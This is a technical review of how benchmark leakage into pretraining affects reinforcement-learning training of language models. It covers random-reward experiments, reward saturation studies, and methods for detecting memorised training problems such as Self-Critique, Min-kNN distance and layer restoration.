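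$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 f\; C\right)$$

where $C$ describes the spread of the random updates and $\nabla^2 f$ the curvature of the measure. This helps to explain why a few big winners can outweigh many small losses when a model starts with a low score. It can't be the whole explanation, because the checkpoints from late pretraining started even lower and gained little.

The results also depend on the scorer. Mao and colleagues' main scorer accepts an answer in several forms and, if it finds none of them, takes the last number in the output. Under a stricter scorer, which requires the answer on its own line in the requested format, all four of the high-scoring runs at the first mid-training checkpoint scored 0% because the models gave correct numbers in the wrong form.

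In other cases the main scorer was too harsh. Some base models answer the question and then invent another one, so the last number, which the scorer grades, belongs to the wrong problem. When Mao's team ignored everything after the start of a new question, the score of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's score hardly changed, at 14.5%. Under this rule, training on the shared answers still raised the mid-training checkpoint's score, to about 39%, but lowered the pretraining checkpoint's to between 21% and 29%. The two checkpoints still respond differently, but the one that got worse now appears to have been more capable at the start. Nobody has validated this scoring rule, so these results are a reason for caution about the original ordering but don't establish a new one.

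### Training on nonsense

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training problems with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Of 32 runs from the last OLMo-2 checkpoint, which began at 20.5% on real problems, four gained more than 10 points, and the best reached 68.5%. The average fell slightly, to 17.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run changed by more than 10 points.

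The effect was even larger for Qwen2.5-7B. With the instruction and random tokens as training prompts, two of its eight runs rose from about 44% to at least 91%, and another fell to zero. The prompts contained no problems and the test problems were new, so the model can't have improved by recalling particular problems. The instruction seems to trigger a way of answering mathematics questions, which random updates then strengthen or damage.

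In the earlier RandomCalculation experiments of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, random rewards gave a Qwen model little or no lasting benefit on newly generated arithmetic. The most likely reason the results differ is difficulty, since working out Victor's change takes only two short steps with whole numbers. Random rewards may bring out a skill on new problems only if the model already nearly has it.

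### Random rewards as a test for leakage

To check their own data, Olmo 3's developers trained the base model with random rewards, unrelated to its answers, and found no improvement on any of their benchmarks. *Olmo 3* presents this as evidence that they had removed the evaluation problems from the base model's training data. The reasoning is that random rewards can't teach anything, so an improvement would have suggested that the model was drawing on leaked answers.

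An improvement would not have proved contamination, as the KOR-Bench and generated-arithmetic results show. Mao and colleagues use the same procedure to measure how much ability a model has that doesn't yet show in its scores. On a clean benchmark, a gain from random rewards could simply mean that pretraining went well.

The absence of a gain from random rewards is also weak evidence that a model is clean. Qwen2.5-Math can complete many MATH problems from their openings, yet random rewards don't always raise its score on them. Mao and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved the model when the training prompts were mathematics problems. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, its score on MATH hardly improved and its score on AMC fell. The leaked problems were the same in both cases, so a developer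 who had used only the conversations would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

Chance can also hide an effect. At the last OLMo-2 checkpoint, three of 32 runs on the generated problems gained more than 10 points. If that is the true rate, a developer who did eight runs would see no such gain about 45% of the time.

Olmo 3 can improve when trained with random rewards. Mao and colleagues started from a late mid-training checkpoint of its 7-billion-parameter version and saw gains of more than 10 points on generated arithmetic in four of eight runs. The best run rose from 30% to 90%. This makes the developers' result somewhat more informative, because it rules out the possibility that the model family never responds to such training. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the problems, the prompt and the scoring, all of which differed between the two experiments.

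Nobody has measured how often random rewards help Olmo 3 when the test has leaked, or how often they help when it hasn't. How much a result should change a developer's estimate of the probability of a leak depends on both rates. Suppose the rates were 80% and 30%, and the developer's initial estimate was 50%. A run without a gain would lower the estimate to 22%, and a run with a gain would raise it to 73%. If the rates were closer together, either result would change the estimate less. The developer could measure both rates by training a copy of the same base model on known problems.

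Even a reliable version of this test could detect leaks only in the evaluation problems, not in those used for reinforcement learning, because a reward decided by coin toss doesn't depend on whether the model recalls an answer, works it out or gets it wrong. Researchers could look for leaked reinforcement learning problems in Olmo 3 by searching its published training text for them, or by checking whether the base model can complete them from their opening words.

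## Do contaminated models in fact saturate earlier?

In the most direct comparison so far, the models with the strongest signs of leakage saturated later. Rahman and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on just eight problems, rewarding correct answers, and recorded when each run's reward levelled off. They didn't vary the leakage, so other differences between the models could be hiding its effect. Most studies that control a model's earlier training have planted test problems or measured something other than the reward curve.

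### Eight problems, three models

One set of runs used mathematics problems from Skywork-OR1, a public reinforcement learning dataset, and another used science questions. The table gives each model's gain, in percentage points, from the start of training to the saturation step. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 science questions that the models could rarely answer before this training.

| Model | Training problems | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
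|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

The partial-prompt tests that revealed leaked problems used larger models from these families, but the small Qwen models probably saw much the same text. The two Qwen models are the cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and differ mainly in the extra mathematical training of Qwen2.5-Math. At the 7-billion-parameter size, that extra training was associated with a much higher rate of completing MATH-500 problems from partial prompts. If leaks made reward saturate early, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B should have saturated before the other Qwen model, but it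 took 132 steps longer.

The gap is almost as large for the science questions, where memorized answers to competition mathematics could not have earned any reward. Something broader than leaked mathematics therefore probably determined how quickly these runs saturated.

### Memorising during reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama memorised its eight training problems during reinforcement learning. Each batch had 64 places, so each problem appeared eight times per step, and the model generated eight answers each time. By step 55, it had generated about 3,500 answers to each problem.

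An experiment with false reference answers supports this reading. The team trained on 2,048 problems and replaced some of the reference answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. On mathematics, Llama's reward curve was nearly the same with 90% false references as with none, but its test scores were lower once half were false. The Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics with up to 70% false references.

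However, each false reference was a mistake the model already tended to make, so Llama may only have needed to make a common mistake more often. A leak could even help explain why Qwen resisted. If a model has the right answer stored, its most common mistake will be rare, so training will have few chances to reinforce it.

Models can also store new content during GRPO after much less exposure. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models for a single pass over 3,609 questions about trivia or particular stories and articles. They took false statements from the reasoning in rewarded answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question. After training on such an answer, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false statements about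 questions outside the training set.

The models learned a false statement almost as readily when they had retracted it later in the same answer, and the effect was strongest on the hardest questions. The test only required them to recognise the statement among four options, which is easier than producing it, and it did not use mathematics problems. But repeating eight problems for hundreds of steps gives a model far more exposure than one pass does. A model can therefore plateau early, with little improvement elsewhere, even if no benchmark problems leaked into its pretraining data.

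### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models memorise. They first measured how varied the answers were, using a language model to group answers with similar reasoning. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety could not explain Llama's early plateau.

They then had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each answer supported its conclusion, and label the answer aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. A solution that counts 15 pairs of Tom's marbles but gives 7 as the final answer would be misaligned. They call the share of aligned answers "faithfulness". On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's were aligned, as one would expect if Llama had memorised the final numbers.

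This measure works less well outside mathematics. On science questions, nearly all the models' correct answers were aligned, yet Llama still saturated early. On artificial graph puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saturated at step 29 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 150, although their shares of aligned answers were similar. The team therefore combined the two measures by measuring variety only among aligned answers. The combined measure fits all three subjects, but with so few models and several candidate measures, one could fit by chance.

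Faithfulness also can't distinguish skill from contamination, because the judge would probably label a worked solution recited from pretraining text as aligned too. Qwen's high faithfulness could therefore come from either.

### What the choice of problems hides

Before training, Rahman and colleagues had each model attempt each candidate problem 16 times and discarded those it solved every time or never. A leaked problem that the model answers correctly 99% of the time would survive this filter only about 15% of the time. But like Olmo 3's filter, this filter would miss most leaked problems whose answers the prompt template partly hides.

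The selection of the eight problems was stricter. The published procedure sorts the surviving problems by number of correct attempts, from 1 to 15, and takes one from each level in ascending order until it has eight. Followed literally, it stops at the eighth level, so each model would have trained on problems it solved one to eight times out of 16, for an average pass rate of 28%.

In the toy model, a leak changes the reward curve only by raising the starting pass rate, so filtering the problems to give every model the same starting pass rate removes most of that effect before training begins. The problems left for Qwen may be ones that never leaked or that it recalls badly. Since the filter depends on the model, Llama and Qwen probably trained on different problems, and Llama's may have been easier to memorise. The saturation steps are reported without a margin of error, so it is hard to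 tell how much they depend on which eight problems each model drew.

The gains on MATH-500 are a poor measure of what the models learned from the specific training problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained as much from eight science questions as from eight mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points from eight graph puzzles. Much of the improvement must come from something a model can learn from almost any problem, such as the answer format. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, notes that format correction is the usual explanation for most of the gains from training on a single problem. The Qwen models were base models that still had to learn the format, whereas Llama had already been instruction-tuned.

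SCP-Hard is a better outside test because it is further from the leaked mathematics. The models that saturated later still rank higher on it, but the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama after mathematics training differ by only about three questions out of 50.

These results count against a simple version of the leakage account, in which a contaminated model saturates early on any mathematics it trains on. They provide little evidence about training sets that still include the problems a model recalls best.

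### More mathematics before reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues also trained one copy of the Llama-3.2-3B base model on about 52 billion more tokens from Nemotron-CC-Math, a collection of mathematical web pages, and left another copy unchanged. They then fine-tuned two versions of each copy on 43,500 mathematics prompts, one with full reasoning traces and the other with only the final solutions.

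When trained with reinforcement learning on eight problems, the models that had learned from reasoning traces took longer to saturate and improved more on outside tests. Extra pretraining increased the improvement, but it did not help a model that had seen only final solutions. Nemotron-CC-Math was screened for a few benchmarks but not for reinforcement learning sets, so the extra tokens may well have included problems from Skywork-OR1. If they did, the leak wasn't enough to make the best-prepared model saturate early.

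Nobody measured that overlap, however. The reasoning traces may also have slowed saturation by teaching the models to write at length. The team raised the limit on answers from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens for these runs, and a model that writes long solutions may need more training steps before it reliably finishes them.

Other experiments suggest that relevant pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased its later gain on MATH from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. The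 more text a model was pretrained on, the more steeply its reward rose, and a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed a similar pattern. A steep reward curve can therefore result from good pretraining.

This benefit may have a limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) varied the amount of hard material in pretraining. Reward rose clearly in later training for models with 20% to 50% exposure, but much less for those with 0% or 100%. The result at 100% resembles what a heavy leak might do, because a well-prepared model has little reward left to gain. But varying the share of hard material is different from leaking particular problems, and none of these three studies isolates the effect of recall.

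### Planted test problems

In the experiment described earlier, Kocyigit and Yildirim controlled the leak by planting GSM8K and MBPP test problems. Further training on clean problems reopened a gap between their contaminated and clean models, but the form of that gap depended on the type of training.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions usually gave the contaminated models a larger advantage on the leaked tests than GRPO did, except in the smallest Qwen model. It gave them almost no extra advantage on similar tests that had not leaked, which suggests that the gain came from recall. After GRPO, the contaminated models also did better on GSM-Plus and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In larger models, the advantage from fine-tuning was more specific to the leaked mathematics test, while the advantage from GRPO was less specific to it.

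GRPO may therefore have turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect two causes: the test problems were high-quality training text, and they had inserted the problems in exactly the prompt format used for evaluation. The matching format would make the contaminated models better at handling that prompt for any problem. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that scores inflated by contaminated fine-tuning stayed high after GRPO on clean data.

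None of this shows whether leaks affect saturation, because the planted problems were test problems and GRPO used the GSM8K training set. Both the clean and the contaminated models were also trained on material related to that training set, since about 6.5 billion of their 25 billion tokens came from OpenMathInstruct, which other models generated from the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Because both had the same exposure to the training problems, a difference in their training reward would not have measured the effect of leaking those problems.

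Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on data that included the MATH test set, and also found that later training can change a leak's effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems made the test solutions more predictable for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but less predictable for models that had seen more than ten, apparently because those models forgot some of the text they had memorized. This differs from the growing advantage that Kocyigit and Yildirim saw, but the two groups measured different things and used different amounts of contamination.

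The effect of contamination on scores also depends on sampling temperature. At temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token, Schaeffer's most contaminated models scored near 100%. At temperature 1, a common setting for reinforcement learning, accuracy at 1,000 copies was about 40 times lower. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For a model with 344 million parameters and 316 copies, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400.

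If a model gives each token of a stored solution a probability of 0.99, it recites a 400-token solution without error about 2% of the time. At 0.999 per token, it succeeds 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning that made each token slightly more certain could therefore raise reward very quickly, even though the model seldom recited the full solution before this training. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so this remains a prediction. It should apply less to larger models, which can often recover from a changed word.

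### Which stored pattern wins

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch in *Echo Chamber*, which gives a better view of what reinforcement learning does with known pretraining material. The models had 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and were pretrained on open mathematical text and up to three collections of synthetic problems. The collections include millions of variations on GSM8K's training problems, and each has a recognisable style of solution. In TinyGSM, one of the collections, the solutions are Python functions with the problem copied into a comment. The team then used reinforcement learning on the GSM8K training problems, mostly with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

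A small model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style during its first pass through the training problems, which was also when its accuracy on the GSM8K test rose fastest. Over the whole run, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly. A model's accuracy can therefore rise quickly and then slow because the model settles on one style of solution, even if it recalls no individual answers.

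Reinforcement learning sometimes favored a less accurate style. When the pretraining mixture included four copies of the collection OpenMathInstruct1, the model started with 62% of its solutions in that collection's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but moved to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar, but the model moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its accuracy fell. Repetition in pretraining can therefore affect what reinforcement learning amplifies, even when it has little visible effect on the model's output beforehand.

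Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of TinyGSM alone, repeating it one, two, four or eight times. Eight repetitions led to both the best final score and the largest gain from reinforcement learning. The gain should have been the smallest if heavy exposure to related problems used up what a model could learn. But TinyGSM contains variations rather than exact copies, and its solutions teach a usable method. Some of the learning also carried over to other problems. After training on GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections improved on MATH-500 from 33.4% to 43.8%, although it had already seen synthetic problems similar to MATH's.

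These results concern test accuracy. They don't include a reward curve for a model with no exposure to GSM8K-derived data, so they can't show whether exposure made training reward level off earlier.

### Seeing the training task beforehand

Two experiments give a model the reinforcement learning task in advance, but by fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one film quotation. Before this training, they fine-tuned some copies to produce the quotation more often, fine-tuned others to avoid it, and left a third group unchanged.

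The models that had practised the quotation quickly reached the maximum reward. Those trained to avoid it never produced it, so training had nothing to reinforce. An unchanged Qwen2-7B, which started with a success rate of about 3.5%, made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Clay and colleagues report that learning depended similarly on the starting success rate for a single AIME 2025 problem whose answer is 117.

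This is good evidence that earlier exposure can make reward rise fast and then stop, but not that the saturation was premature, because the whole task was to produce one quotation and there was no wider ability left to learn.

*SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) comes closer to the case of leaked training problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, using 20,000 statements with translations. They then ran GRPO on about 16,000 statements, of which 0%, 30% or 100% came from the fine-tuning set. The table gives the share of single attempts that compiled and that a language model judged faithful to the original statement.

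| Training | School-exam problems | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.0% | 14.3% |
| GRPO, 0% seen before | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, 30% seen before | 48.6% | 22.9% |
| GRPO, 100% seen before | 40.6% | 14.7% |

When the model had already seen every training problem with its solution, GRPO brought practically no benefit. The run with 30% overlap had the highest average training reward but did worse on both tests than the run with no overlap. Higher reward without better test results would be one sign of premature saturation.

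Recall doesn't fully explain the pattern. If stored translations were raising the reward, the run with 100% overlap should have had the highest reward, and it didn't. That run also saw fewer different problems over the two stages, which could partly explain its poor result. The runs were too short to show a plateau clearly, and translation is a different task from finding an answer. Still, this experiment is the best direct evidence that earlier exposure to the training problems can make reinforcement learning less useful.

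### Problems that are merely easy

A model can also run out of useful training signal because it has learned the mathematics. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on MATH's training problems with its long reasoning mode turned off. The model could already solve 82.5% of MATH's test problems. They argue that such easy problems leave GRPO with too many groups in which every answer is correct.

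Their remedy, Mixed-CUTS, generates half of each group normally. In the other half, after an ordinary opening, the model chooses with equal probability among its few most likely next tokens, as long as each is reasonably probable. This makes it try routes that it would usually neglect. If the two halves have mean rewards $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the variance of the whole group is

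$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_1 - \mu_2\right)^2$$

Suppose all eight normal answers are correct, but only six of the eight exploratory ones are. The rewards have no variance within the normal half, but a variance of about 0.11 across the whole group, so GRPO has a learning signal again.

Ordinary GRPO raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 21.5% to 26.6%, and Mixed-CUTS raised it to 41.7%. Ordinary GRPO therefore plateaued well before the model had learned all it could from its training problems. It still nearly doubled the AIME 2025 score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, from 11.7% to 22.8%. Even with a high average score, a model gets many problems wrong some of the time. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* used only MATH problems that its model already solved reliably, and ordinary training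 on them changed the average score over five benchmarks by just 0.1 points.

Liang and colleagues attribute the saturation to easy data, but their experiment can't separate the effect of easy data from that of leakage. The base version of Qwen3-4B showed clear signs of recall in the partial-prompt test. MATH may be easy for this model because it learned the methods, memorized some of the problems, or both.

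### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added reinforcement learning problems to the pretraining data of one of two otherwise identical base models and compared the models' reward curves. Researchers could write 3,000 new problems with solutions and divide them at random into sets A, B and C. They would continue pretraining two copies of an open base model on the same text, adding set A to one copy's data and set B to the other's, so that both copies would see the same amount of competition-style mathematics.

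Next they would train both copies on set A with GRPO, using the same prompts and settings, then return to the two pretrained copies and train both on set B. In each pair of runs, only one model would have seen the training problems before. They would test the trained models on set C, which neither copy had seen, to measure what the models learned. They would need several random seeds, because Bansal's team found that some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve at all.

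The researchers shouldn't filter the problems by each model's own pass rate, since that would remove the best-recalled problems from only the contaminated model's set. They should also record when the average reward over all sampled groups passes fixed levels such as 0.5 and 0.9, instead of relying on the usual saturation step. They would need to vary the number of planted copies.

If leakage causes premature saturation, the model that has seen the problems should plateau sooner and improve less on set C. If it plateaus sooner but improves just as much, the leak has only sped up training.

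A third run would help separate the effect of recall from the effect of easy problems. The model that hadn't seen set A would train on new problems easy enough that its starting pass rates matched the contaminated model's on set A. The two reward curves should then look similar. If the contaminated model still improved less on set C, the cause would be recall rather than the high starting pass rate.

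## How can recall be recognised in a model trained by reinforcement learning?

The easiest test is to ask a model for the final answer and forbid any working. Researchers can also compare several solutions to the same problem, or alter the model's layers and see which answers it no longer gives. These tests take more work, and so far their results have been harder to interpret.

### Answering without working

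The tester shows the model a whole problem, tells it to write only the final answer, and flags the problem if the answer is right. Unlike a partial-prompt test, which hides some of the question, this test prevents the model from writing out the steps it would normally use to calculate the answer. Each attempt uses a few tokens, compared with hundreds or thousands for a written solution, so a developer can test an entire training set.

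Developers already use versions of this test, mainly to remove problems that are too easy or can be guessed. For the first stage of Qwen3's reasoning training, Alibaba dropped questions that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without written reasoning, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a stricter rule, intended to exclude problems that a model can solve through memorization or shallow heuristics. It removes any problem that Qwen3-8B solves at least once in four attempts with its long reasoning mode turned off. For questions meant to require a web search, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) samples 32 answers from a model that has to rely on stored knowledge, and keeps only questions with a pass rate below 0.3.

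The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. If a model guesses at random among eight equally plausible answers, it will be right at least once in four attempts 41% of the time, but right in at least 30% of 32 attempts less than 1% of the time. However, the 32-attempt rule misses more weakly memorised answers. If a model produces a stored answer in 20% of its attempts, the four-attempt rule catches it 59% of the time and the 32-attempt rule only 9% of the time.

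Guessable answers are the main source of false alarms. The answer to the problem about Tom's marbles is 7, which a model could easily guess. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) removes questions with eight or fewer possible answers and then has a large model vote on whether each remaining question is easy to guess. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists more cases, including questions that name the candidate answers, questions about the rank of a matrix, and questions whose answer is unusually common across the training set, such as 0, 1 or π. It also excludes questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition or formula, since these involve memory of general knowledge rather than of a leaked problem.

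A tester can estimate the rate of lucky guesses by shuffling the answer key, so that each guess is scored against another problem's answer. If 20% of guesses match their own problem's answer and 6% match a shuffled one, chance matches on common answers account for less than a third of the correct guesses.

Shuffling doesn't correct for short computations. A model does some calculation internally before it writes each token, so it may find the number of divisors of 24 without writing any steps. More capable models can do more of this, so the same hit rate is weaker evidence of recall in them. New problems of similar difficulty provide the missing baseline, because the model can guess or quickly calculate their answers but can't have stored them.

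The test also misses some recall. A model may have memorised a worked solution but be unable to give the answer without reciting it. To look for recall in a particular training run, the developer has to test the base model that the run starts from. Testing Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct can show that a question is guessable, but not what a different base model has memorised.

A strict test of recall limits the output to a few tokens. Turning off a model's reasoning mode isn't enough, because the model can still write out its steps in the answer. Base models often ignore instructions, so the tester may also need to include several example questions with bare answers in the prompt.

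### Why the usual detectors weaken

Most statistical detectors of leaked text rely on the probability that a model gives to each token. A common summary is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follows a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Pretraining raises the probability that a model gives to text in its corpus, so unusually low perplexity is a sign that the model has seen a passage. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 1.11 if it gives every token 0.9. A related detector, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a memorised passage should contain few tokens with very low probability.

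Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, explain why these methods do badly at identifying the problems used in reinforcement learning. The model learns from its own answers, and training doesn't raise the probability of a fixed reference solution, so a detector has no particular text to check. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more predictable on problems it never trained on, which makes those problems even harder to distinguish from the ones it did train on.

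Reinforcement learning can hide contamination from earlier training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that, when a model had seen test problems during fine-tuning, detection scores fell after GRPO while the inflated accuracy remained. A developer who has the base model should therefore run likelihood tests on it before reinforcement learning begins.

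### Asking for a second solution

Tao and colleagues propose a different detector, Self-Critique. They reason that a model that has been rewarded for solving a problem in one way will find it hard to leave that path, even when asked to. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem at temperature 0. For each token, the tester records the entropy, $H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of candidate token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is torn evenly between two.
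2. The tester shows the model its own solution, says that it may or may not be correct, and asks for a different line of reasoning. The model answers at temperature 0 again, and the tester records the new entropies.
3. The tester pads the shorter list of entropies with zeros and measures how similar the two lists are.

If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two lists, the score is

$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

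The cosine is 1 when the padded lists are proportional, and the length ratio lowers the score when the original lists differ in length. For example, if the first solution has entropies 0, 1, 0, 1 and the second has 0, 1, 0, the cosine is 0.71 and the length ratio is 0.75, so the score is 0.71 × 0.75 = 0.53. A high score suggests that the model trained on the problem.

Because the cosine compares entropies position by position, an extra sentence at the start of the second solution would shift everything after it and could lower the score, even if the mathematics were the same. The method also needs to show the model its first solution. When Tao and colleagues asked only for an unconventional approach, without showing that solution, detection fell to near chance.

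The detector was tested on problems planted in three reinforcement learning sets. Half of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 were added to a set of about 46,000 mathematics problems, and 50 problems were added to each of two smaller sets of logic puzzles. In one of these, Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who is lying. In the other, SAT (satisfiability), the solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Each planted problem appeared two or three times.

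The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen planted problem above a randomly chosen unseen one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
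| Change in likelihood after unrelated text | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Change in entropy after unrelated text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Self-Critique has the best average AUC, about 0.70, and it averaged 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. These AUCs are too low to identify reliably which individual problems a model has seen. If the scores of seen and unseen problems formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen problems would catch only about 30% of the seen ones. The AIME results are also imprecise. With 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, an AUC of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.91.

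Self-Critique did much worse in an independent re-test by Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), reported in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. Its average AUC across eight models was 0.51. On the four models that followed Tao's own design for the logic puzzles, it scored between 0.43 and 0.54. Zhang's team capped answers at 1,024 tokens and by default sampled at temperature 0.7, whereas Tao and colleagues had found that Self-Critique works best at temperature 0, so the settings may explain part of the gap. If so, a detector that depends so much on its settings would still be hard to rely on.

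Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Min-kNN Distance, needs no token probabilities. It samples 32 solutions to a problem and measures the edit distance between each pair, divided by the length of the longer solution. It then takes each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest. Low values mean the model keeps writing nearly the same solution. The average AUC was 0.70. For four publicly released models, the seen problems came from training sets and the unseen ones mostly from harder competitions, so the difference in difficulty could have raised the AUC. But on the four models with planted puzzles, where the comparison was fairer, the average was still 0.68.

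The method takes 6.65 seconds per problem on Zhang's hardware, compared with 2.22 for Self-Critique and 1.43 for perplexity. A training set of 40,000 problems would take about three days with the method, one day with Self-Critique and 16 hours with perplexity.

Both methods were designed to detect which problems a model saw during reinforcement learning, but a developer investigating its own run already knows this. Both methods are also less accurate when problems leaked in pretraining. Tao and colleagues added half of GSM8K's test set to the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model, and Self-Critique scored only 0.59. It scored 0.88 on the tenth of the problems that were least likely to have leaked earlier, judging by perplexity, and 0.54 on a random tenth. One plausible reason is that a model that memorised a solution in pretraining repeats it whether or not reinforcement learning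 rewarded it.

A developer could instead apply either method to the base model and compare the results on the training problems with those on new problems. If only the solutions to the training problems were repetitive, that would suggest that the model was recalling stored text. But the training problems could also be easier, and a model tends to solve an easy problem the same way every time.

### Changing the model's layers

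*Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports the most invasive tests. The researchers searched for where recall begins inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao's team had trained with spurious rewards.

One study first measured perplexity at the start of training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps of rewarding incorrect answers. In Qwen, the perplexity of the correct answers on MATH-500 fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. On the newer LiveMathBench, answer perplexity stayed high. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both measures rose. The study calls the Qwen pattern the "Perplexity Paradox" and interprets this as a sign that training strengthened a direct link from the question to a stored answer, at the expense of the model's general command of language.

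Full-text perplexity also rose in the other two models, so the fall in answer perplexity, which was specific to the suspected model, is more informative. However, LiveMathBench is a weak control for that fall because the untrained model solves fewer than 10% of its problems. Training is unlikely to raise a model's confidence in the right answer to a problem it can't solve, whether or not the problem leaked.

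Each of the model's 28 layers contains a feed-forward block, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. The researchers next undid the training of some of these blocks by restoring their values from the base model, first in layers 18 to 20 and then in layers 21 and 22. They tested the altered model on problems they labelled "leaked", meaning those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

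| Problems labelled leaked | Base model | After spurious training | Layers 18–20 restored | Layers 21–22 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78% | 98% | 86% | 92% |
| MinervaMath | 50% | 88% | 72% | 78% |

Restoring the layers made almost no difference on problems the model had solved both before and after training. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to that signal.

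The first column shows a problem with the label. By definition, the base model got all of these problems wrong when the researchers sorted them, yet it later solved 78% of the MATH-500 group, so it could evidently solve most of them under slightly different conditions. If a model solves a problem half the time both before and after training, there is a 25% chance that it will fail the first time and succeed the second, which is enough for the problem to get the label. The label also includes problems that the model began to solve because of a better answer format or the switch to writing code that Shao's team described.

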